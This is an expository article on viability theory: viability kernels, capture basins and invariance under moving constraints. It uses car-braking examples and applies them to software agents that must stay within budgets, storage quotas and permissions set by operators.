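# Viability kernels and recoverable states for AI agents under changing constraints

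## Viability kernels and capture basins

Viability theory is the mathematical study of systems that must stay within a set of acceptable states and whose future depends partly on someone's choices. The *viability kernel* is the set of acceptable states from which at least one course of choices keeps the system acceptable forever. The *capture basin* of a target is the set of states from which some course of choices reaches the target in finite time without passing through an unacceptable state. AI agents, which are programs that act over many steps on someone's behalf, work under limits on what they may spend, store and access, and people change those limits while the agents run. Whether an agent can still keep to the limits, or return to them after a breach, depends on where its current state lies relative to these two sets.

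The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory from the 1970s on. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) traces its start to 1976 and an attempt to express the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* in mathematics. Chance became a rule that lets a system move in several directions from the same state, and necessity became the condition that the state never leave a given set. The founders had economies and living things in mind at least as much as machines. *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory* (Aubin and Cellina, 1982) contrasts the approach with optimal control, which looks for the best course by some criterion and so presupposes a decision-maker who knows the future and fixes the whole course at the outset. Viability requires only that the course stay within the limits. Limits on software usually work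 the same way. For example, an operator who caps an agent's spending doesn't mind which of the courses it can afford the agent takes.

### A car and a software agent

Consider a car on a straight road that ends at a wall. Its *state* is everything about the present that matters for the future, here the position x and the speed v. The state includes speed because two cars at the same position with different speeds have different futures. The *control* is what the driver can choose, an acceleration u between −a (full braking) and +a (full throttle). The *dynamics* describe how the state changes under the control. Position changes at rate v, and speed changes at rate u. The *constraint set* K contains the allowed states, those with x ≤ b, where b is the position of the wall.

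Now suppose a company's agent runs computing jobs and buys capacity for them. Its state includes the permissions it holds, the money it has spent, the data it has stored and the actions it has under way, such as running jobs and unbilled orders. Its control is its next action: starting a job, cancelling one, deleting a file, placing an order or waiting. The dynamics cover the effects of that action and events that happen regardless, such as invoices falling due. K contains the states with spending under budget, storage under quota and no action outside the agent's permissions.

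Like the car's speed, the agent's actions under way affect whether it will stay within its limits. If the agent has a budget of 100 dollars, has spent 70, and has placed orders for another 40 that it can't cancel, it is under budget now but will go over. A dashboard that shows only money spent leaves out the 40 dollars already committed.

### The two sets in symbols

Write s for a state, u for a whole schedule of controls over time, and φ(t, s, u) for the state that results at time t from starting at s and following u. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016), in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, define the kernel in essentially these terms:

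Viab(K) = { s ∈ K : for some u, φ(t, s, u) ∈ K for every t ≥ 0 }

For a target T inside K, the capture basin is

Capt(K, T) = { s ∈ K : for some u and some t ≥ 0, φ(t, s, u) ∈ T, and φ(r, s, u) ∈ K for all r from 0 to t }

The condition "for some u" means that a state belongs to the kernel if at least one schedule from it always satisfies the constraints, even if many others break them. From a state of K outside the kernel, every schedule breaks the constraints at some finite time.

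*The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) defines a set as viable when at least one evolution from each of its points stays in it, and as *invariant* when every evolution does. The invariance kernel is the set of states from which the constraints hold whatever anyone chooses. The two properties coincide when each state has only one possible future. For the car, the viability kernel covers most of the road, but the invariance kernel is empty because full throttle held long enough reaches the wall from anywhere.

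The difference between invariance and viability matters for software. An agent without payment credentials has invariance with respect to its budget because it can't overspend no matter what it does. An agent that has a company card and money left is only viable. Membership in the viability kernel establishes that an acceptable course of action exists, but it isn't evidence that the agent will take it.

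### The braking car

At 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², a car needs v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the wall, it has hit nothing and so is inside K, but it can no longer avoid the collision. Full braking delays the impact as long as possible, to 2 seconds, and the car is still doing 10 m/s when it hits. If the driver coasts, it hits after 1.5 seconds. Until the impact, an inspector who checked only the constraint would find it satisfied.

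The kernel follows from the stopping distance. For v above 0 it consists of the states with

x + v²/(2a) ≤ b

and for a car at rest or rolling away from the wall, x ≤ b is enough. A short calculation shows why the boundary lies exactly there. The quantity x + v²/(2a) changes at the rate v + vu/a. Under full braking u equals −a, so the rate is zero and the quantity stays constant until the car stops, at which point it equals the car's final position. Any gentler braking makes it grow. No control can bring it down while the car moves forward, so a car that starts above b ends up past the wall.

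Roboticists have their own names for states outside the kernel. Parthasarathi and Fraichard (2007), in *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle*, call a state an inevitable collision state if a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, works the same example with unit mass and unit force, where the stopping distance is v²/2, and points out that the region of inevitable collision grows with the square of the speed although the obstacle stays the same size. At 40 m/s the car above would need 160 metres to stop. LaValle notes that for a system without momentum, which can halt instantly, the region shrinks to the obstacle itself. K and Viab(K) then coincide, so checking the constraint is as good as checking the kernel. The same would be true for an agent that could cancel everything it had started,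 instantly and without loss.

In more complicated surroundings, the doomed region can have a very different shape from the obstacle. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a network of corridors. If the plane has no way out and no room to turn, every state inside the cave is doomed, as is every state outside it from which the plane can't avoid flying in.

### Finding the kernel by removing states

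For a system that moves in steps, as software does, there is a simple procedure. Start with all of K. Remove every state from which no control leads to a state still in the set. Some of the states that remain may have depended on those just removed, so repeat, and stop when a round removes nothing. In symbols, with f(s, u) as the next state, K₀ = K and

Kₙ₊₁ = { s ∈ Kₙ : f(s, u) ∈ Kₙ for some u }

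Here is the computing agent reduced to six allowed states, with "overdrawn" as the one state outside K.

| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| A | No jobs running | A, B |
| B | One job running | A, C |
| C | Several jobs running | B, D, F |
| D | Binding order signed for more than the budget can cover | E |
| E | Invoice due | overdrawn |
| F | Agent has locked its own account | F |

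The first round removes E, whose only successor lies outside K. The second removes D, which was acceptable only as long as E was. The third removes nothing, because C still has B and F, so the procedure stops. The kernel is {A, B, C, F}. D and E break no rule, so a check of the rules alone would pass both.

Kₙ is the set of states from which the agent can satisfy the constraints for n more steps. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which covers ecosystem management in discrete time, calls this set the viability kernel until time n and uses it to approximate the true kernel from above, since Kₙ always contains it. Any set in which every state has a successor in the same set, such as {A, B}, approximates the kernel from below. The kernel is the union of all such sets and therefore the largest of them. If an engineer stops the removal early, the remaining set still includes states outside the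 kernel. A self-sustaining set found by other means is safe, though it may be smaller than the kernel. The removal must end after a few rounds with six states, but it may go on forever with infinitely many. Whether a program can carry it out in general is a separate question.

Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, ran a version of this procedure on simple models of running, in which a body bounces along on a springy leg. The state was the height at the top of each hop, and the action was the angle at which the leg comes down. They divided states and actions into an 800-by-800 grid, discarded the pairs that end in a fall, and then trimmed pairs and states in turn until nothing changed. They repeated the trimming because a runner may be able to avoid a fall on this step and still be bound to fall a few steps later. Such cases were rare in their models, and the final set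 was almost the same as the set that avoids immediate failure. For the car, the two sets are very different. The value of looking ahead depends on how much each action limits the system's later options.

The procedure for finding the capture basin adds states instead of removing them. With A as the target, it starts with {A}, adds B because B has a step to A, and then adds C because C has a step to B. No other state qualifies, so the basin is {A, B, C}. State F is in the kernel but not the basin, because the locked agent will never overspend but can never get back to work. LaValle gives a similar example of a car that has driven into a dead-end alley and can't reverse. LaValle classes the car as trapped but outside the region of inevitable collision, because it can avoid collision by standing still.

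### The condition at the boundary

A car moves continuously, so "the next state" has no meaning for it, and the test of a set has to use velocities. If a set is to hold an evolution, then at each point of its edge some available velocity must point inward or along the edge. To make this precise for sets with corners and cusps, mathematicians use the contingent cone T_K(s), which Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi introduced independently in the 1930s. A direction w belongs to T_K(s) when

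lim inf (as h → 0⁺) of d(s + hw, K)/h = 0

where d is the distance to K. In words, there are arbitrarily short moves along w that end at a distance from K that is tiny compared with the length of the move. Well inside K every direction qualifies, so the condition has force only at the edge.

Mitio Nagumo proved the basic theorem in 1942 for systems without controls. Let K be closed and let the velocity f(s) depend continuously on the state. Then every state of K has an evolution that stays in K for at least a while if and only if f(s) ∈ T_K(s) for every s in K. With a bound on how fast f grows, the same condition guarantees an evolution that stays in K forever. According to Aubin, other mathematicians rediscovered the theorem many times over the next twenty years. Necessity is easy to prove because an evolution that stays in K has a velocity tangent to K at every moment. To prove sufficiency,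 Aubin builds an approximate path out of short straight steps, moves the end of each step to the nearest point of K, and shows that as the steps shrink, some of these paths converge to a true evolution inside K.

With controls, the condition becomes

for every s ∈ K there is a u ∈ U with f(s, u) ∈ T_K(s)

where U is the set of available controls. Aubin and Cellina prove that it suffices when K is closed, U is closed and bounded, f is continuous, and the velocities available at each state form a convex set within a common bound. Convexity means that any blend of two available velocities is available as well. A throttle satisfies this and an on-off switch doesn't.

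In the car example, K itself fails the tangency test. At the wall with v above 0, the position increases at rate v whatever the choice of u, so every available velocity of the state points out of K. The kernel passes the test. At a point on its curved boundary x + v²/(2a) = b with v above 0, the velocity of the state points inward or along the boundary only if v + vu/a ≤ 0, which means u ≤ −a. Full braking just satisfies this. In general, for a continuous system under the conditions above, the kernel is the largest closed subset of K that passes the tangency test.

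### Which controls keep the state in the kernel

The calculation for the car gave more than a set. It also gave the control that works at each point, and the rule that assigns to every state of the kernel the controls that keep the state in the kernel is the *regulation map*:

R(s) = { u ∈ U : f(s, u) ∈ T_Viab(K)(s) }

Aubin and colleagues say the whole theory aims to provide such maps. For the car, R(s) contains every acceleration when the state is strictly inside the kernel, but only full braking when the state is on the curved boundary. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) shows the same pattern for a lake and the farm next to it. The managers can choose any control inside the kernel, but only some controls on its boundary. Outside the kernel, even the most severe restriction fails to keep the lake within its limits.

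Inside the kernel, any action is safe for an instant, but a system that acts in steps has fewer safe choices because it must hold each action for a whole step. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, comfortably inside the kernel, and the driver decides once a second. If the driver coasts for one second, the car will be 30 metres from the wall and can no longer stop in time. Safety in discrete time therefore depends on a set of state-action pairs, where each action keeps the system in the kernel. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) shows that a policy that always picks from this set never fails, and that a single pick from outside it leads to failure in finite time. In the six-state example, the only pair to forbid within the kernel is the step from C to D.

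Massiani and colleagues warn that a list of permitted actions can be flawed even if every action on it is good, because one of them may lead to a state where the list permits nothing. Rule-writers could apply this by requiring that each permitted action must lead to a state where the list permits at least one action.

The size of the kernel does not determine the breadth of the regulation map. Heim and Spröwitz compared a leg with an ordinary spring to a jointed leg whose stiffness varies as it bends. Both had the same kernel, but the jointed leg had far more viable state-action pairs, so its controller had more room for error at each step. Two agents could likewise have the same recoverable states but differ greatly in how easily a poor decision takes them out of those states.

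### When the constraints shift, and two meanings of "recoverable"

So far we have treated K as fixed, but an agent's constraints seldom are. An administrator may revoke a permission, a finance department may cut a budget halfway through the month, a new law may shorten the time a company can keep data, or other users may fill a shared disk. Such change in the constraint set is called *drift*, and it can turn a recoverable state into a lost one while the agent does nothing. The car travelling at 20 m/s with 50 metres of clear road before the wall is inside its kernel. If a lorry pulls out and stops 20 metres in front of the wall, the car is now outside the kernel, even though its position and speed haven't changed. Changing constraints require a set K(t) for each time t and separate theorems.

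Drift also reveals two meanings of "recoverable". Aubin introduces kernels and basins through two problems. The first is to find evolutions that start inside K and remain there as long as possible. The second is to find evolutions that start outside K and return as soon as possible. A state is recoverable in the first sense, *able to stay*, if it lies in the viability kernel of the current constraints. It is recoverable in the second sense, *able to return*, if the constraints are already broken and some course of action restores them in finite time.

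An agent may be able to stay within a limit without being able to return to it after a breach, and vice versa. Suppose an agent has spent 60 dollars of a 100-dollar budget and has uncancellable orders for 30 more. It can stay within the budget. If the operator cuts the budget to 80, the agent is still within the limit but can no longer stay there, because the orders will bring its spending to 90. If the operator cuts it to 50 instead, the agent is in breach at once and can't return, because it can't unspend money. An agent that holds 400 gigabytes when its storage quota falls to 300 is also in breach, but it can return by deleting files.

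Returning to K is a weak goal, because an agent that gets back under its limit with a large invoice still to come will soon exceed it again. The sensible target is the kernel of K, Viab(K). The route back runs outside K by definition, but some wider limits L usually still apply along it. For example, an agent over its quota may delete files, but not records that the law requires the company to keep. The states from which the agent can reach Viab(K) while staying within L form the capture basin Capt(L, Viab(K)).

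An agent whose state is in K but outside the kernel can't return to the kernel without breaching a constraint, unless someone changes the problem. Monnet and colleagues prove that if a target lies within the kernel, so does its whole capture basin in K. From any state in that basin, the agent can follow controls that reach the target without leaving K, then switch to controls that keep it in K from there on, so the starting state was already in the kernel. Aubin and colleagues say the problem can be changed by correcting the dynamics, the constraints or both. For the agent, an operator might negotiate a right to cancel the orders, or raise the budget.

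Four very different kinds of evidence bear on how well these ideas apply to working agents. Proofs hold for every system that meets their assumptions, but a real agent may not meet them. Experiments with robots and vehicles test kernels where the dynamics are well known and the state is measurable. Tests of language-model agents come closer to the software case, where nobody can write down the dynamics. Records of deployed agents show which breaches occur and what people managed to undo, though in most cases nobody had computed a kernel.

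## Proofs about constraints that move

When the lorry pulled out in front of the car, K changed and the car's state didn't. With a constraint set K(t) that depends on time, position and speed no longer settle whether a state is acceptable, let alone recoverable, because the date matters too. Mathematicians deal with this by making the date part of the state. The pair (t, x) replaces x, and the dynamics gain one more line, which moves the clock t forward at rate 1 whatever the agent does. The allowed pairs form the *graph* of K:

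Gr(K) = { (t, x) : x ∈ K(t) }

The graph is a fixed set even though the constraints move. For example, an interval that shrinks over time becomes a fixed wedge in a plane with time on one axis and position on the other. The definitions of the kernel and the capture basin apply to the wedge unchanged. The viability kernel of the graph is also a set of pairs of time and state, and its slice V(t) contains the states from which, starting at time t, some choice of controls keeps the agent inside K(s) at every later time s.

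### A storage limit with a known schedule

Suppose an agent keeps customer records under a limit that a new rule phases in. It may hold 100 records now, 80 after one step, 60 after two and 40 from the third step on. It can delete up to 10 records per step and doesn't have to add any. If it holds n records now and deletes as fast as it can, it holds n − 10k after k steps, so it can satisfy every limit L_k exactly when

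n ≤ min over k of (L_k + 10k) = min(100, 90, 80, 70, 80, 90, …) = 70

The same calculation from each later step gives the whole moving kernel.

| Step | Limit | Kernel: most records from which the agent can comply forever | Records held by an agent that starts with 75 and always deletes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 75 |
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 65 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 45 |

The agent that starts with 75 records is under the limit at steps 0, 1 and 2, but it is outside the kernel from step 0 because it will be over the limit at step 3 however hard it works.

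The *frozen-time kernel* is the kernel computed as if today's constraints would never change. Under a constant limit an agent can comply forever by doing nothing, so at step 0 the frozen-time kernel is n ≤ 100. A monitor that recomputed it at every step would still pass the agent with 75 records three times in a row and then find it in breach. Holding the agent to 40, the tightest limit that will ever apply, is safe, but it rules out every state from 41 to 70 because it ignores the agent's ability to delete records.

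An agent that looks only part of the way ahead would accept an intermediate number of records, 90 if it plans one step ahead and 80 if it plans two. Only a plan that reaches step 3 gives 70, and looking further changes nothing because the limit has stopped falling. In general, nobody can tell how far ahead to plan without knowing the schedule. For robots, *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) sets a separate criterion that a robot among moving objects should reason over an infinite horizon, or at least until it reaches a goal where it is safe.

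Engineers could compute such kernels before viability theory existed. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) work backwards from the last constraint set. At each earlier step, they keep the states that satisfy that step's constraint and from which some control leads into the set computed for the next step. For the record-holding agent, the procedure starts from 40 at step 3 and gives min(60, 40 + 10) = 50, then min(80, 50 + 10) = 60, then min(100, 60 + 10) = 70. They also cover disturbances, which they treat as moves by an opponent. If up to 3 new records may arrive at every step, the agent can count on a net reduction of only 7 per step, and the results become 40, 47, 54 and 61. An agent that starts with 65 records may still meet every constraint, but this is no longer guaranteed.

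With a bounded schedule, the removal procedure of the previous section removes every state, because a computer can store time only up to some finite T and the clock carries every evolution past T, out of the stored region. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* (Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari, 2015) describes three ways to avoid this. The general one is to make time T a target and compute the states that are safe until then, with no guarantee afterwards. If the constraints stop changing at T, as the record limit does, the clock can stop there too, and the result holds forever. If the constraints repeat with period T, the clock can jump back to zero, as it could for a budget that renews every month.

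### One suitable velocity is enough

The corresponding theorems for continuous time are about *tubes*, which are sets that change with time. Aubin (1987), in *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem*, calls P a viability tube when, at each time t and each state x in P(t), at least one available velocity v makes the pair (1, v) tangent to the graph of P. The 1 is the rate at which time advances, and tangency has the same meaning as in Nagumo's theorem, so the condition requires that the agent have some way of moving that keeps up with the boundary. Aubin proves that a closed tube has this property if and only if each of its states is the start of at least one evolution that stays in the tube. The proof adds a clock to the state, stops the clock at the final time, and applies the theorem for fixed sets.

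The assumptions are close to those for fixed sets. The velocities available at each state and time must form a closed convex set and grow at most in proportion to the size of the state. They must also be upper semicontinuous, which here means a limit of available velocities is itself available. Under these assumptions there is a largest closed viability tube. When K has a closed graph, the largest one inside K is the moving kernel V(t).

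A constraint can drop suddenly, but a kernel can't. Frankowska, Plaskacz and Rzezuchowski (1992), in *Set-Valued Approach to Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*, point out that if every state of a tube has an evolution that stays in it, and speeds are bounded, then the tube can shrink only a little in a short time. Suppose the record limit falls from 100 to 40 at midnight and the agent can delete 10 records an hour. The kernel begins to narrow at six in the evening, by 10 records an hour, until it meets the new limit. Before six o'clock the frozen-time kernel is correct. From then on it is too large, although no rule has changed yet. (The theorems need a closed graph, so at midnight itself the old limit must still apply and the new one must start just after.)

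Frankowska and colleagues also allow the dynamics to change abruptly with time, as when a deletion service runs only in alternate hours. The tangency condition then has to hold at almost every moment instead of at every moment. This extension matters for software because its abilities change on schedules as much as its limits do. Mathematicians have since extended the theory to other settings. *On the Viability and Invariance of Proper Sets under Continuity Inclusions* (2023), for example, replaces the state with a probability distribution, which could describe a crowd, and again uses tangents to the graph of the moving constraint.

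### When every evolution has to stay inside

Invariance, under which every possible evolution respects the limits, extends to moving constraints in the same way. Alaoui, Wafo Wembe and Saoud (2026), in *Algebraic Characterization of Time-Varying Set Invariance*, give a test for it that consists of inequalities. They write the constraints as g_i(x, t) ≤ 0, where each g_i measures how close the state is to breaking limit number i. The set K(t) is invariant if and only if, at every point of the boundary and for every limit that is exactly met there,

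∂g_i/∂t + ∇g_i · v ≤ 0 for every possible velocity v

The left side is the rate at which g_i changes along an evolution. Its first term comes from the limit moving and its second from the state moving. When g_i is zero, it must not rise.

Necessity follows as in Nagumo's theorem. For sufficiency, suppose an evolution is a distance d outside the graph. Every velocity at the nearest point of the graph is tangent to the graph, and the velocities at the two points differ in the outward direction by at most kd for some constant k. The distance therefore grows at a rate of at most kd, and because it starts at zero, it stays at zero.

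The constant k comes from a one-sided Lipschitz condition, which limits how sharply velocities change between neighbouring states. The result fails without this condition. For example, under the rule x′ = √|x| with the constraint x ≤ 0, the velocity at x = 0 is zero, so the inequality holds and the state can stay there. But x = t²/4 follows the same rule from the same starting point and leaves the set, so the set is viable but not invariant.

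Alaoui and colleagues also assume that the velocities form closed convex sets and vary continuously, that K(t) is closed and has a closed graph, and that the g_i are continuously differentiable. Their last assumption is the Abadie constraint qualification, which requires the directions that the inequalities permit to be exactly the directions tangent to the graph. This condition allows corners where many limits meet, which a more common condition on the gradients excludes. Every fixed polytope (a shape with flat faces) satisfies it. Alaoui and colleagues extend this to moving polytopes, but the graph of a moving polytope is usually curved, so the condition must be checked separately. For example, the interval 0 ≤ x ≤ (1 − t)³ violates it at t = 1, where the interval shrinks to a point and then vanishes.

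The equivalence predates the 2026 theorem. Aubin proved in 1987 that a tangency condition on all velocities is sufficient for invariance, and Frankowska and colleagues proved in 1992 that it is necessary and sufficient for tubes that change without jumps. The 2026 theorem turns the geometry into inequalities that a program can evaluate, including at corners. Time-varying barrier functions build a similar inequality into the controller. In *Safety for Time-Varying Parameterized Sets Using Control Barrier Function Methods*, Usevitch and Sahleen (2025) use them to keep moving bodies apart.

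The record-holding agent illustrates the difference between viability and invariance. Suppose it deletes records in continuous time at any rate r between 0 and 10, and the limit is the kernel's boundary, n = 70 − 10t. Then g = n − 70 + 10t, and on the boundary g changes at the rate 10 − r. The kernel passes the viability test because deleting at the full rate makes this rate of change zero, but it correctly fails the invariance test because an idle agent makes it 10. Applying the 2026 theorem to an agent with choices requires first fixing a policy, such as deleting at the full rate until the schedule ends, and then testing the single velocity that remains.

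With several limits, viability requires a single control that satisfies all the inequalities in force at once. Suppose an agent is at both its storage limit and its network traffic limit, both limits are falling, and it must upload a backup of each file before deleting it. It could meet either limit alone, but every action that reduces storage adds traffic, so the state is outside the kernel.

### Reducing the test to linear programs

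For the linear system x′ = Ax with limits H(t)x ≤ h(t), the test becomes a finite calculation at each moment. K(t) is then a polytope. Write H_i and h_i for the i-th row of each, and a prime for the rate of change. On the face where limit i is exactly met, the inequality reads

(H_i′ + H_i A) x ≤ h_i′

Its left side is linear in x, so its largest value on the face occurs at a corner, and Alaoui and colleagues show that checking the corners is enough. There may be a great many of them. A box in 20 dimensions has 40 faces and 1,048,576 corners. They avoid the corners with Farkas' lemma, a classical result about when one linear inequality follows from others. It replaces the corner checks with a search for a matrix Λ whose off-diagonal entries are non-negative and which satisfies

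H′ + HA = ΛH and Λh ≤ h′

This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. With m limits it has m² unknowns, so the box has 1,600. The system x′ = Ax has no control input, so the method checks an existing controller rather than designing one.

A program can run the check only at selected moments, and Alaoui and colleagues' rule for the time in between is wrong as stated. They require the inequality to hold at each check by at least the gap between checks times a constant, which bounds how fast the two sides can change at a fixed state. A counterexample is x′ = −x with the limits −16 ≤ x ≤ 24 − 8t + t²/2, checked at t = 0 and t = 16. The constant is 1, so the required margin is 16. At t = 0 the upper limit is 24. A state there falls at speed 24 while the limit falls at speed 8, which leaves a margin of 16. At t = 16 the upper limit is 24 again but rising at speed 8, which leaves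 32. At the lower limit, which is fixed, the state moves inward at speed 16. Every check passes, but a state that starts at 0 stays there, and the upper limit is below 0 between t = 4 and t = 12. The margin leaves out how the state's velocity at the boundary changes as the boundary moves. A check at t = 4 would have exposed the problem, and a sound rule would need a larger margin.

Their electrical engineering example also has a numerical error. In it, the frequency deviation of an inverter in a small power grid must stay within a band that narrows from 1.0 to 0.1 radians per second. Alaoui and colleagues report that the band satisfies the condition when it contracts at rate 1.5, but it doesn't with the parameters they list. At the start, at the corner with angle −0.5 and deviation 1.0, the deviation increases at 20 × 0.5 − 5 × 1.0 = 5 while the limit falls at 1.35, so the frequency immediately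 leaves the band. Neither error affects the theorem about boundaries, which correctly rules out both examples.

### A wall that approaches

Return to the car, and let the wall move towards it at speed c, so that b(t) falls at rate c. Stopping no longer helps, because a stationary car gets hit. The gap stops shrinking only when the car backs away at speed c. Suppose it can accelerate in reverse as hard as it brakes, and the road behind it is clear. Going from v to −c takes time (v + c)/a, and the gap shrinks by (v + c)²/(2a) meanwhile. For v + c above 0, the kernel is therefore

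x + (v + c)²/(2a) ≤ b(t)

and for a car already backing away at speed c or more, x ≤ b(t) is enough. The boundary inequality confirms this. With g = x + (v + c)²/(2a) − b(t), the movement of the wall contributes c, and the movement of the car contributes v + (v + c)u/a. The sum is (v + c)(1 + u/a), which is zero under full reverse acceleration and positive under anything gentler.

With a = 1 and c = 2, a car at rest needs a gap of 2, but the frozen-time kernel allows a gap of zero. The car from the previous section, travelling at 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², needed 40 metres before a fixed wall. If the wall approaches at 10 m/s, the car needs 90 metres.

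Fraichard derives the same formula and then uses it to criticise working robots. The museum guides Rhino, Minerva, Robox and Rackham all relied on collision-avoidance methods that treat a moving person as a stationary object, which is the frozen-time error. Yet they had run in crowds for long periods without noticeable collisions. Fraichard conjectures that they managed this only because visitors got out of the way. He had no experiment to prove it, but the possibility makes a collision-free record weaker evidence that a robot's method is safe. A software agent checked only against current limits might look equally reliable for as long as its operators keep granting it extensions.

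### Drift speed and control speed

The formula for the approaching wall assumes that the car can reach speed c in reverse. If its top speed in reverse is V and V is less than c, the gap shrinks at a rate of at least c − V forever. Every starting state ends in a collision, and the infinite-horizon kernel is empty. The question that still has an answer is how long the car can last. It should accelerate backwards until it reaches V and then hold that speed. If T is at least the time (v + V)/a needed to reach V, the car avoids the wall until time T exactly when

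x + (v + V)²/(2a) + (c − V)T ≤ b(0)

For a shorter T the condition is x + vT − aT²/2 + cT ≤ b(0). With a = 1, c = 2 and V = 1, a car at rest with a gap of 10.5 lasts 10 seconds, and each additional unit of gap adds one second. A finite-horizon kernel like this is still useful if help can arrive within T, for example if an operator can stop the wall.

The agent's kernel isn't empty, even though the record limit falls by 20 per step and the agent can delete only 10, because the limit stops falling after three steps. The agent can start 30 records below the limit and use up that margin while the limit falls. If the limit fell by no more than 10 per step, the kernel would equal the limit at every step and the frozen-time kernel would be correct. So for an agent that can act at full speed immediately, the frozen-time error arises only while the drift is faster than the control. The car, however,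 needs time to change its speed. Even a wall moving well below the car's top speed will hit a stationary car if the gap is smaller than c²/(2a). Many software agents are like the car, since they have to wait for approvals or running jobs before they can start to comply.

### Targets that move

The capture basin extends to moving sets in the same way, by turning both the target and the constraints into fixed sets in time and space. Suppose an auditor will accept the record-holding agent only if it has at most 30 records at step 3. The agent can delete 30 records by then, so it can start with at most 60, and the capture basin is smaller than the kernel. If the auditor comes at step 2 instead, the agent can start with at most 50, so the basin shrinks although neither the storage limits nor the agent has changed.

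Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, treat the general case, in which an opponent may try to keep the system from its target. They let l(x, t) ≤ 0 describe the target and g(x, t) ≤ 0 the constraints, and give each evolution the score

min over τ of max { l(x(τ), τ), max over s ≤ τ of g(x(s), s) }

The score is zero or less exactly when the system reaches the target without breaking a constraint on the way. Fisac and colleagues prove that the capture basin consists of the starting points whose score is at most zero when both sides play optimally, and that the score under optimal play solves a differential equation. Earlier methods for moving constraints added time to the grid as an extra dimension, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Fisac and colleagues need no extra dimension because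 solving the equation backwards from the final time already passes through every moment, so their method takes about as much computation as for fixed sets.

The score doesn't depend on what happens after the system reaches the target. An agent could satisfy the auditor at step 3 and break a limit at step 4. If recovery is meant to last, the target at each time should therefore be the moving kernel V(t).

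### Schedules, speed bounds and drift that the agent causes

So far the agent has known its schedule, but more often it knows only how fast a limit can move. Suppose the record limit is 100 and may fall by up to 20 at any step, but never below 40. The agent has to prepare for the worst case, which is the earlier schedule, so it can again start with at most 70 records. If it starts with 70, it must delete 10 immediately in case the limit falls. If it knew the limit would stay at 100 for ten steps before falling, it could start with 100 records and begin deleting later. If the floor is 0 instead of 40, the worst case continues until step 5 and the agent can start with at most 50 records, so the safe starting number depends on how far the limit can fall as well as how fast.

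The same reasoning covers a wall that may approach at any speed up to c, and the kernel is the same as for a wall that always approaches at c. A robot that can't see all of its surroundings is worse off, because a moving object may come from a place it can't observe. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi state in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* that nobody can guarantee in general that such a robot will avoid collisions, and they settle for a weaker level of safety. Bouguerra and colleagues describe one such level, passive safety, which guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens.

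When the agent's own conduct changes the limit, K(t) is the wrong description because the limit has no single schedule. The limit has to be part of the state instead. Suppose a regulator lowers the agent's next limit by 20, to a minimum of 40, whenever the agent holds more than 60 records. The agent starts with 80 records and a limit of 100. After one step it holds 70 with a limit of 80, and after two it holds 60 with a limit of 60. Because it no longer holds more than 60, the limit stops falling and the agent can comply forever. Under the fixed schedule, 80 records were too many. An observer who extrapolated from the limit's fall from 100 to 80 to 60 would wrongly classify a recoverable state as unrecoverable.

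If the state includes the limit and the agent can raise its own quota, the calculation will count a state as recoverable even if the agent can recover only by raising the quota. An operator who doesn't want that kind of recovery must leave quota-raising actions out of the control set before computing the kernel.

### What the proofs take as given

All of these results assume that the dynamics are known. The kernel of 70 records is correct only if the agent can delete 10 per step. If it can delete only 8, the kernel is min(100, 88, 76, 64, …) = 64, and an agent that starts with 70 will meet every limit until the limit reaches 40, when it will still hold 46. Engineers can measure a car's braking, but how fast a software agent can delete records depends on services that may be slow or unavailable and on whether the agent uses its tools correctly.

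The proofs also require future limits to be known, or at least bounded. The kernel at the start is 60 if the final limit is 30 instead of 40, or if the limits of 60 and 40 each arrive one step early. Some slips are repairable in theory. *Control problems on infinite horizon subject to time-dependent pure state constraints* (2023) assumes that the moving set changes at a bounded speed and that suitable controls exist at its boundary, and gives estimates that relate an evolution straying slightly outside the set to a neighbouring one that stays inside. The constants in these estimates don't depend on when the slip occurs, but the estimates also assume that the path of the constraint set is known. If the record-holding agent had no bound on the next limit, it could be sure of complying only if it held 10 records or fewer, the most it can delete before that limit takes effect.

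## Models of recovery after a constraint has been broken

An agent that starts with more than 70 records can't meet the falling storage limit at every step, even if it always deletes the maximum of 10 records per step. It may still be recoverable in the second sense, which means it can return to within the limit after breaching it. Suppose it starts with 90 records and deletes 10 per step.

| Step | Limit | Kernel | Records held | Excess over the limit |
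|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 90 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The agent is over the limit for three steps, with a total excess of 40 record-steps, and is back within it at step 5. If it deletes nothing until it is in breach, it still holds 90 records at step 1 and is then over the limit for five steps, with a total excess of 90 record-steps. Waiting one step, before the agent had broken any rule, more than doubles the total excess.

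These figures are the best the agent can do at the assumed rate of 10 deleted records per step. If it deletes only 8 per step, it is over the limit for six steps instead of three, and the total excess rises from 40 to 72.

### Why the target is the moving kernel

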